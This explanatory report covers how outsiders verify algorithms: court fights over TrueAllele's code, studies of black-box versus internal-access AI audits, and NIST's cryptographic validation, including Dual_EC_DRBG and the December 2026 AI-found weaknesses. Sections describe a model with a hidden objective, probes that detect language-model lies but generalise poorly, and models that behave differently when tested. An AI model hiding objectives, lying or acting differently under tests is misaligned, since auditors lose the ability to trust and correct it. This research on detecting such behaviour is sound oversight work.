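The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, reviewed the field in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, issued as a draft in 2021 and in final form in December 2024. In the draft, NIST found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable these methods are. According to Bove, the final version keeps that point but drops a concern about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. Laboratories may hold much of the data that would settle Lerer's objection,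 but outsiders cannot analyse it until the laboratories publish it.

### Rulings since *Pickett* and a bill in Congress

In March 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in Anderson's case that prosecutors could use TrueAllele without disclosing its code. Bove, writing for the court, reasoned that the legal standard was whether the defence could test the program, and that the defence could do so. The defence had the algorithm and a log of changes to the code. Cybergenetics had also run five unaffiliated programs on the same data and got similar ratios.

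The agreement between programs is good evidence against a serious coding fault, since five other teams are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The programs could still share a doubtful statistical assumption. Bove's description of source code as "just a compilation of words and programmer syntax" that implements the algorithm is less convincing, because FST's code did not implement the method its makers had described.

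The two courts also disagreed about whose acceptance of the software counts. The New Jersey judges included computer scientists in the relevant scientific community, while Bove limited it to forensic DNA specialists. The disagreement comes partly from different legal tests. New Jersey's court applied an older rule under which general acceptance decides whether the evidence is admitted, while federal courts treat it as one factor among several.

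Defence experts have now seen some of TrueAllele's code. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania allowed a review under a protective order, and one of the experts later testified for Anderson. The expert wanted more access than he had received, and identified no specific fault from that review. Anderson's lawyers did not ask the *Ellis* court to relax its order so that he could say more.

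According to Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026), judges have admitted TrueAllele after a challenge more than fifty times, and higher courts have upheld its reliability in all nine appeals on that question. The count leaves out *Pickett*, which the company lost, because that appeal was about access to the source code. Federal courts have not approved this kind of software unconditionally. Bove mentions a 2024 decision, not binding on later cases, in which the Ninth Circuit ruled that admitting STRmix results without a hearing on their reliability was a harmful error.

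The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which Representative Mark Takano first introduced in 2019, would settle the question of access nationwide. The *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), the version he and Dwight Evans introduced that February, would stop companies from using trade secrets to keep evidence from the defence. It would also create federal testing standards and a testing programme, combining remedies that the two sides have tended to present as alternatives.

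Cybergenetics' *H.R. 4368*, a response to the 2019 bill, objects that defendants can already see such code under confidentiality agreements, that testing standards exist, and that weaker trade secret protection would discourage innovation. The strength of the first objection depends on the terms of the agreements, which in Pickett's case included the million-dollar penalty. Congress did not pass the 2024 bill before its term ended in January 2025, and defendants have continued to seek access case by case.

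## Experiments on what auditors can find from outputs alone

The judges who ruled on TrueAllele had to guess how much a reader of its code would find that a tester would miss. Researchers can measure this by giving auditors different amounts of access to a system with known faults and comparing what they find. These experiments, mostly on small models, suggest that outputs are enough to measure how differently a system treats two groups if the provider answers honestly, but are a poor way to detect dishonest answers.

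### The dispute over access

In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call that claim unsubstantiated. They argue that, for a rigorous audit, auditors should be able to see the trained model's parameters and internal activity, and to retrain it. They also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

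Much of their case concerns rare failures, which an auditor who sees only outputs has to find by guessing. An auditor who sees the parameters can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and keep changing the input in the direction of a failure. Retraining the model on a few examples can also show whether it still has a harmful ability that the developer tried to train away. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on an openly available model whose internals the researchers could see. This is good evidence that seeing internals helps people find failures, although outsiders found these failures without seeing inside GPT-4 or Claude 2.

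Casper and colleagues add that outputs don't show which part of a system is responsible for them. A chatbot's harmless reply may come from the model or from a filter placed after it. They also consider explanations inferred from outputs unreliable and of little help to anyone repairing the system.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, answers critics of output-only audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Her audits use all the historical data the company can get, so they measure how a system treated real people instead of relying on invented inputs. She agrees that output tests can't locate a fault, but says an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong. She thinks the people who fix the problem should find its cause, and that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. O'Neil doesn't care how an algorithm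 reasons if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

This is persuasive for a lender or a hospital with years of complete records, where the harm shows up as worse results for some group. But a system that nobody has used yet has no such records. Past records also reveal little about a fault that a rare input triggers, since n cases without a failure only limit the failure rate to about 3/n. The cause of a failure can also affect the verdict, as in American law, which treats a car that pollutes because of an undersized catalyst differently from one that detects the emissions test.

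Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a position between these two. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its parameters, and the finished model. The same data or the same design can produce models that behave quite differently, so only the finished model shows how the system will behave. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor needs at least to query it. The same output test can also be used on many systems, and it can still be used after a developer redesigns a model.

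They accept that auditors need more than outputs to answer some questions. Around 2017, a formula in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. The company's own data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have seen the weight and asked the company to justify it long before anyone measured its effects.

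### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence is strong enough. The burden of proof is on the auditor if the system is presumed to comply with the rule, and on the provider if it is presumed to break it.

The choice can determine the result. Suppose a city limited the gap between men's and women's selection rates to 5 percentage points, and a hiring tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The measured gap is 10 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

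√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.07,

or 7 points. A tool with a true gap of 5 points would show one of 10 or more about a quarter of the time, so an auditor who presumes compliance can't conclude that the tool broke the rule. An auditor who presumes non-compliance can't clear it either. Even if the tool advanced exactly half of each group, the employer would need records of about 540 men and 540 women to show with 95% confidence that the gap was within 5 points.

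An employer gains by handing over as little data as possible if the auditor presumes compliance, and by handing over more if the auditor presumes noncompliance. New York City's rules on hiring tools call for enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify which presumption applies. Cen and Alur point out that a test can reject a presumption at a given level of significance but can't confirm one in the same way. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply, the audit may never produce a significant result, however much data the employer supplies.

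### What access, data and computing power each contribute

An auditor with little access may be able to compensate with more queries or better analysis. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by varying access, data and computing power together. For each combination they trained a probe, a small neural network that learns from examples with known answers to measure or detect a property of the model under audit. They measured computing power by the probe's number of parameters, and scored each probe on examples it had not seen.

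A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the numerical score behind a yes-or-no answer, or the probabilities of the words in a reply. Each further level gave access to one more layer, starting with the one nearest the output.

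There were three tasks:

- Measuring fairness: the researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data to give yes-or-no answers about members of two groups. The probe had to estimate the gap between the groups' average answers from 4 to 100 queries.
- Detecting manipulated answers: for 1,500 similar models, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The researchers chose the substitutes to look plausible, and the probe had to pick out the false responses.
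- Detecting lies: four openly available language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, judged whether simple statements were true or false. Some had instructions to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions, and had to identify the lies.

For fairness, the table shows how much the average error fell, on a scale where 0.01 is one percentage point. For the other tasks, it gives the probability that the probe rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

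| Task | Outputs only | Adding internals | Adding queries | Larger probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | works well with enough queries and a large probe | error falls by 0.01–0.03 | error falls by 0.04–0.10, except with small probes | error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulated answers | 0.50 | score rises at most levels | helps up to about 100 per model | rarely helps |
| Lies | 0.78–0.91, depending on the model | first layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less | adds 0.17 without layers, 0.06 with them | adds at most 0.035 |

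Sampling theory predicts the fairness result. The fairness gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can measure it from outputs alone, and O'Neil's approach fits this task well. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of a directly measured gap can be as high as 10 percentage points, and with 5,000 in each it is at most one point.

Access mattered most for detecting manipulated answers. A yes or no alone does not show which input produced it, and neither more queries nor a larger probe raised the probe's score above guessing. Access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. This brought the average across all budgets to about 0.69, so internals were necessary but did not make the typical probe reliable. The numerical score alone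 revealed a cruder kind of substitution almost every time. In the main experiment, the developer's false response came with the real internal activity for the substitute input. Goyal and colleagues expect that inventing consistent activity across several layers would be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test a developer who tried.

For detecting lies, access to one layer helped more than many extra transcripts. A probe with 100 transcripts and the layer nearest the output scored 0.92 on average, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no layers scored 0.90. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Mistral's model was an exception, since deeper layers kept improving the score and more transcripts could make up for missing layers.

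These high scores are for the kind of lie the researchers trained each probe on. They also tested the probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With all the layers and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these other kinds. When models gave a wrong multiple-choice answer under a harmful-sounding request, the probes for two of the language models did no better than guessing. Extra transcripts usually made scores on other kinds of lie slightly worse. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies for some other reason.

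This weakens one of the arguments for white-box access. Casper and colleagues suggest that an auditor could check whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics by looking for signs of those politics in its internal activity. They argue that if no detector can distinguish conservative users from liberal ones there, the model is unlikely to treat them differently. But a detector may also find nothing because it was trained on the wrong examples.

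Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Their measurements are a starting point, but regulators can't yet use them to look up how much of each an audit needs. The models in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, and a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. Their probes also learned from examples the researchers had already labelled as honest or false, which an auditor facing a new system might not have.

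### Searching for hidden objectives and planted flaws

An auditor often doesn't know what kind of fault to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an exercise in which teams examined a language model with a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

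The result supports deeper access, but it doesn't show how much the parameters and the training data each helped. This matters because a company might let an auditor see its training data under supervision but refuse to release the parameters, or the reverse. One team's failure also doesn't prove that the outputs contained no clue.

Queries did better in a blinded test of medical models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to predict either death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. They made three flawed copies of each model. One underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

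The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It examined each of the 32 models three times, without knowing which had flaws, by sending the model data on invented patients and analysing the predictions. The median run on a flawed or clean model took 16 minutes. A program judged the replies by rules the researchers had fixed in advance.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is better counted as 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversals. A script the researchers wrote for this test found all 24 flaws, but they knew which three kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also listed those three kinds, so the test doesn't show how well it would find an unfamiliar one.

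The flaws were also large. In the subgroup cases, a patient whose predicted risk should have been 50% got a prediction of about 27%, and the affected groups made up 6% to 13% of the patients used for training. An auditor who tries many kinds of patient will come across such a group, but would almost certainly miss a fault that depends on one particular 64-bit value.

False alarms were a bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% of those failed the check that Liu and Yang had set beforehand. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to pass, typically a jump that would move a risk of 50% to about 54%. The program found no trace of the reported problem in 15% of the checkable reports.

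In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first in the list, which would help a user who already knew that the model was faulty. A user who didn't know would have more trouble, because 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also produced a list of at least one problem. In 11 of those 21, the first problem listed was not in the model. More queries can settle most such claims, so a program could check the list before a doctor or regulator spends time on it.

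Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the parameters of two clean neural networks. It wrote formulas that reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% when it could only send queries. The parameters added almost nothing to its description of these networks, but the researchers did not test whether having the parameters would help it find flaws. The result is compatible with the hidden-objective exercise because a network that takes 25 facts about a patient is small enough to map with queries, whereas a language model accepts any text.

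### Providers that answer auditors differently

All these uses of queries, except the test of manipulated answers, rely on the provider giving the auditor genuine outputs. Cen and Alur say black-box tests of AI are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in real use, but they leave protection against manipulation to future work. The guarantee holds only if the auditor gets the same answers as a customer. Volkswagen's emissions tests failed a similar condition, because its cars polluted less when regulators tested them than when customers drove them.

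*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent case. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and removed the ads those searches would find. The regulators saw fewer scam ads, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on its advertisers.

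Godinot and colleagues calculate how little a provider would need to change in a fairness audit. They measure fairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' chances of a favourable answer:

d = P(yes, given group 1) − P(yes, given group 0).

It subtracts one selection rate from the other, whereas New York's impact ratio divides them. A system passes if the absolute difference is at most a tolerance ε.

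Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the true gap among the auditor's 400 test cases is 6. With 200 cases from each group, every changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a point. Two false answers are then enough to bring the gap down to 5. In general, the number of false answers a provider needs is at least

(|d| − ε) × n,

rounded up, where n is the number of cases from the smaller group. If only 40 of the 400 cases came from the smaller group, a single false answer could be enough.

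Auditors can try to catch false answers with control queries, whose true answers they already know, for instance because they have asked the same questions as ordinary customers. If the provider has falsified m of N answers, and each of k control queries has a chance q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − qm/N)ᵏ.

If the provider gives two false answers in 400 and each control query has an 80% chance of going unrecognised, five control queries would catch the provider only 2% of the time, and fifty would catch it 18% of the time.

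### Hiding the auditor's questions

The defence that Godinot and colleagues propose keeps the provider from finding out which answers count:

1. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of candidate cases that resemble the system's ordinary use.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short value that commits it to the table without revealing the answers.
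3. The auditor picks a random sample of the candidates and adds the control queries.
4. The auditor retrieves the answers to those cases from the table, using a method that hides from the provider which entries it reads.
5. The auditor calculates the gap and compares the control answers with the known ones.

Step 4 uses private information retrieval. Suppose the table holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes this choice as the list 0, 0, 1, 0, encrypts each number and sends the list. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the answer in the same position and adds up the results, which gives

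0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 1.

The encryption lets the provider do this arithmetic without decrypting anything, so it returns the third answer without learning which one it sent. The auditor learns only the answers it asked for, which protects the provider from having thousands of its outputs copied.

Retrieval takes little time or data when the table is small. A table of 128 kibibytes can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and one retrieval from a table of that size took about a thousandth of a second and used 8 kibibytes of data. Four hundred retrievals would take under half a second, not counting the initial setup. With a table of eight gibibytes, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds. The provider also has to run its model on every candidate, which takes little computation for a credit-scoring model and much more for a large language model.

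Godinot and colleagues used formulas to calculate the benefit for three datasets, assuming that the provider wants to hide half of its gap. For American criminal records, with race as the protected attribute, the provider would need 39 false answers among 1,389 in an ordinary audit, and 156 among 2,778 candidates under the new protocol. Fifty control queries would detect this 68% of the time in the ordinary audit and 90% in the new one. For a hate-speech classifier, where the smaller language group made up 8% of the candidates and the gap was under one point, the chance of detection would rise from 1.5% to 2.8%. Nobody has yet observed these detection rates in an audit of a real company.

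The gain also depends on how cautious the provider is. In all seven comparisons, the provider that can't see the sample removes the whole gap from the table to be safe, while the provider that can see it removes just enough to pass, which is why the share of false answers doubles. A provider that accepted roughly even odds of passing could falsify the same share of answers as before, and the control queries would catch it no more often. But it would fail about half of its audits, whereas in an ordinary audit it could be sure of passing.

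Auditors can also hide their queries among those of ordinary users. Hospitals and employers, for example, could each query a model with their own real cases and share only the totals for each group. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) assume that a platform can't distinguish such queries from normal traffic. They warn of a new danger, that some auditors may secretly work for the platform. In one test with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones who invented their totals were enough to make an unfair model look fair.

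Their defence limits how many queries each auditor can contribute per round and gives less weight to auditors whose new reports don't fit their earlier ones. Comparing auditors with one another would work less well, because an honest hospital with unusual patients would also stand out. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, the method never judged a very or moderately unfair model to be fair. Models close to the fairness threshold were harder to judge, because a small shift in the estimate can change the verdict.

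### Proving which model gave the answer

The digest in Godinot and colleagues' protocol stops a provider from changing its table after the auditor has started reading, but it doesn't show that the answers came from the model customers use. A provider could fill the table using a better-behaved model, and only the control queries would reveal the substitution.

The cryptographic commitment that Kroll and colleagues proposed for program files can also cover a model. The provider adds a long random number to the model file, computes and publishes the digest of the result, and keeps both the number and the file secret. Without the random number, an outsider could identify a simple model by computing the digest of every possible version and finding the one that matched. A scoring formula with five weights, each a whole number from 0 to 100, has only about 10.5 billion versions.

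The provider must still show that the committed file produced a particular answer. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the file. A common illustration involves a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who doubts that the balls differ. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Someone who sees the colours can always tell whether the balls were swapped. Someone who is bluffing has a 50% chance of being right each time, and so less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Even after 20 correct answers, the friend doesn't know which ball is red.

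For a model, the provider has to prove that the committed parameters turn a given input into a given output. Software expresses the calculation as a long list of equations, and the provider proves that it knows parameters that satisfy them all. If auditors and customers both received such proofs for the same digest, they could confirm that they were dealing with the same model.

Researchers have designed zero-knowledge proofs for training decision trees fairly, for audits that reveal neither the model nor its data, and for certifying the fairness of a system in use. Godinot and colleagues note that these methods typically need the provider's active cooperation and may require a lot of extra computation. A language model with billions of parameters performs billions of multiplications for each piece of text it generates, and the proof has to account for all of them.

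Proving only a random sample of answers would take less computation than proving every answer. If a provider used a different model for 1% of its customers' answers, demanding proof of 300 random answers would expose it about 95% of the time. The provider would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones it must prove. Special hardware could instead certify which program it runs, but everyone would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

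A proof of this kind covers only what the provider committed to. If the digest leaves out a filter or a hidden instruction to the model, the provider can change either without invalidating the proof. Every update needs a new digest, and earlier test results don't automatically apply to the new version. A proof also wouldn't expose a model that detects tests and behaves differently during them, because the same model runs in tests and in use. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so their digests would have matched.

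To look for such behaviour inside a model, auditors need access to its internals, which companies resist partly because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce that risk. An auditor could send analysis programs to the developer's servers, perhaps after trying them on a mock model, and receive the results without being able to copy the parameters. Some of those results could still help someone reconstruct the parameters, so the auditor and developer would need a way to settle disputes over particular requests.

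Auditors could also work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements, much as financial auditors handle their clients' secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Developers already trust their own employees with the same information, and Casper and colleagues point out that rival companies regularly try to hire those employees.

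## Approved cryptographic algorithms in the United States

American federal agencies may protect sensitive data only with cryptography that NIST, the federal measurement agency, has approved. NIST keeps a list of approved algorithms, which are published mathematical procedures for tasks such as encrypting a message or signing a document, and a list of products that implement those algorithms and have passed tests. The tests are good at catching a product that departs from its algorithm, but a product that correctly implements a weak algorithm still passes. This gap became urgent in December 2026, when the public learned that AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

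### The two lists and who must use them

NIST usually approves an algorithm only after outsiders have spent years trying to break it. In 1997 it invited designs for a new cipher, and one of the 15 candidates became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. AES uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Public-key algorithms, such as RSA and those that use elliptic curves, let strangers agree on a secret key or check each other's signatures. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so NIST began looking for replacements in 2016. It published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

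Researchers have found serious weaknesses in several candidate algorithms. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium took about an hour on a single processor core to break SIKE, which had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its researchers had used a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Neither had become a standard, so the discoveries did users very little harm.

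The second list covers cryptographic modules. A module is the part of a product that does the cryptography, and may be a software library, a chip or a whole device. NIST has run the validation programme with the Canadian government since 1995. American agencies, and many contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information for them, must use validated modules whenever they protect such information with cryptography. Under this requirement, NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Private companies may use unvalidated modules, but those that sell to the government need a validation certificate.

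The National Security Agency (NSA) has a separate, shorter list for classified and military networks. It omits P-256, a very common elliptic curve that NIST approves for civilian agencies.

### How a product gets its certificate

Validation starts with the algorithms and then moves on to the module that contains them:

1. The vendor or its laboratory tells NIST's test server which algorithms and key sizes the product supports.
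2. The server generates inputs and sends them without the answers.
3. The product processes the inputs and returns its outputs.
4. The server compares these with the outputs of a reference implementation. If they all match, NIST issues an algorithm certificate.
5. An accredited private laboratory, which the vendor pays, examines the whole module. It checks, for example, that the module tests itself at start-up, erases keys when it should and, at the higher security levels, resists physical tampering.
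6. NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report, ask questions and issue the module certificate.

In one of the AES tests, the product performs 100 batches of 1,000 encryptions, and each result feeds into the next, so an early mistake changes every later result. Some signature algorithms use random values, so the same message can have many correct signatures. For these algorithms, the server checks mathematically whether the signature is valid instead of comparing it with a stored answer. It also sends damaged signatures to see whether the product rejects them.

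Step 5 goes beyond output testing because the laboratory can read the module's source code to compare it with the documented design. The vendor does not have to show the code to customers.

### Why output testing works well here, and what it misses

Unlike a hiring tool, AES has an exact specification that determines every bit of the result for any key and message, so two people working independently can calculate the same result.

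The tests cover a tiny share of the possible inputs, since a 128-bit key and a 128-bit block of text can combine in 2²⁵⁶ ways. But a good cipher mixes its input so thoroughly that changing one bit of the message changes about half the bits of the result. Most programming mistakes in such a cipher make nearly every output wrong, so a few hundred tests will find them.

This argument is weaker for public-key algorithms, which do arithmetic on very large numbers and may go wrong only when a digit carries in an unusual way. In January 2015 the OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, fixed a squaring routine that gave a wrong answer for about one random input in 2⁶⁴ on one type of processor. Random tests had no realistic chance of finding this bug, and they would also miss a deliberately planted trigger that was equally rare.

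A product can give correct outputs and still be insecure. If an implementation takes slightly longer for some keys than for others, an attacker who measures the timing may be able to work out the key. Faults may also lie outside the validated module. The Heartbleed flaw, which exposed data across the web, was in a part of OpenSSL that its module certificate did not cover.

What output testing finds depends on what the tester looks for. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated RSA keys from a small, regular subset of the possible prime numbers. Each key worked correctly, and products containing the chips had passed validation. The pattern became visible only when the researchers compared large numbers of the chips' keys, which they did without access to Infineon's code. They estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit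 key would cost at most $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time.

### Dual_EC_DRBG, an approved algorithm with a suspected back door

None of these tests checks whether the algorithm itself is sound. NIST's most damaging failure in judging soundness was approving the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006. Cryptographic products make their keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys.

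The generator uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number *s*, its current state. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is impractical. At each step the generator calculates *s*Q and releases most of the result as its random output. It then calculates *s*P, which gives the next secret state.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person can take the output and calculate

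*d* × (*s*Q) = *s* × (*d*Q) = *s*P,

which reveals the next state and therefore all later outputs. With ordinary numbers in place of points, let Q = 5, *d* = 3, P = 15 and *s* = 7. The output is 7 × 5 = 35, and multiplying it by 3 gives 105, the same as *s*P = 7 × 15. Anyone could find this *d* by dividing 15 by 5, but there is no practical equivalent of that division on the curve. The real generator also holds back 16 bits of each output. This leaves an attacker with at most 65,536 possibilities to try, which takes a computer very little time.

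Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility at a conference in August 2007. They did not claim that anybody knew *d*. But nobody had explained how the points were chosen, and the generator was far slower than the three alternatives in the same standard. The standard described how users could generate their own *Q*, which would have removed the danger, but products had to use the published points to be validated.

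NIST kept Dual_EC on its list for years after the warning. In September 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had put a weakness into the standard and become its sole editor. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC, removed it from a draft revision in April 2014 and finalised the revision in June 2015. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product.

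Nobody has publicly produced the *d* for NIST's points, so the existence of a back door is well supported but unproven. Reading source code could not settle the matter, because the code contains P and Q but not *d*. Output testing helped even less, because a product had to reproduce the suspect generator exactly to pass.

The tests also missed an ordinary fault. In December 2013 OpenSSL's developers disclosed that the Dual_EC generator in their validated module did not work at all in normal use, although it had passed every required algorithm test, so evidently nobody had been using it. Juniper's network devices did use Dual_EC, with a different Q, and the unauthorised code that went undetected in them for years had replaced that Q with another.

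In September 2025 NIST announced plans to revise the random-number standard again, to reflect advances in research.

### How long validation takes

Algorithm tests are quick because servers run them, but the module review is slow because it depends on people reading reports. OpenSSL released version 3.0.0 in September 2021 and received a certificate for its module 11 months later. Version 3.1.2, released in August 2023, didn't receive its certificate until March 2025, the same month that general support for the 3.1 series ended. The certificate was still useful because users could combine the validated module, by then 19 months old, with a newer version of the surrounding library.

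Staff losses have added to the delay. A NIST official quoted by CyberScoop said the queue would be much shorter if the programme had not recently lost people, and that NIST had made its progress despite the loss.

A certificate applies to particular versions of a module. If the vendor fixes a bug, the patched version is not validated until NIST has accepted the change. Minor changes and fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities go through shorter procedures, while a major redesign needs a full new submission. Until the patch is validated, an agency may have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a patched version without a certificate. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, eased this conflict in January 2025 by letting providers run updates to validated modules before the updates themselves were validated.

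Certificates also expire, normally after five years. FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2, the module standard from 2001, and NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day on which a certificate under the old standard could remain active. After that date, the remaining certificates were to move to a historical list. Agencies should not choose a module from that list for a new system, but they may keep using it in existing systems and buy more copies for them. A module can be moved to the list without anyone having found a fault in it, so the list is a poor guide to which products are dangerous.

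NIST has tried two ways of shortening the queue. After a lighter review, it issued some interim certificates that were valid for two years instead of five. It is also trying to have laboratories submit their evidence in a form that software can check. A draft report published by NIST in September 2025 describes that project's progress as of April. Automation will probably not remove the whole delay, because software can confirm that a laboratory ran a required test much more easily than it can judge whether a written description of a module's design is adequate.

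### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards. The most important was a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Outside cryptographers had received the results two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) was reassuring about current use because, at the key sizes in NIST's standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. However, the attack means that longer keys would add much less protection against quantum computers than researchers had believed. The group expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break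 the existing public-key systems with far fewer resources.

The other findings, which concern older cryptography, are unpublished. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some systems in current use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged those responsible for the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

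On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they said the weaknesses "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics, which rules out a programming error in a particular product. The companies said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

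Outsiders have been trying to identify the algorithms from the NSA's advice. The NSA told operators to find and remove several methods that it does not approve for national security systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. It suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a possible stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred that P-256 and other 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred a larger curve and 3,072-bit RSA. The agency would probably have published much the same list without any new attack.

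Hurst's objection removes most of the list's value as evidence, but there are other hints, though none identifies the algorithm with certainty. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which includes attacks that are faster than expected but still impractical. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that the government had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

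If the suspicion about P-256 is right, civilian agencies rely on an approved algorithm that the government knows is weaker than its users believe. Every validated product that implements it would still pass NIST's tests.

In a short statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk systems. Soghoian points out that this confidence seems to refer to the published lattice papers and not to the secret findings. According to his summary of the rest of the statement, NIST is reviewing whether its older standards are still adequate and will soon bring forward the dates for retiring them.

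### Replacing an algorithm that weakens too soon

NIST had set those dates only weeks earlier. Its October plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), identifies the algorithms that a quantum computer could break and their replacements. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the timetable, which the table compares with two others.

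| Who | What changes | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | their own systems move to post-quantum standards | first half of 2027 |
| The most sensitive federal systems | post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys | end of 2030 |
| The most sensitive federal systems | post-quantum signatures | end of 2031 |
| Everyone who follows NIST's standards | NIST deprecates the older public-key algorithms | after 2030 |
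| Everyone who follows NIST's standards | NIST disallows them | after 2035 |

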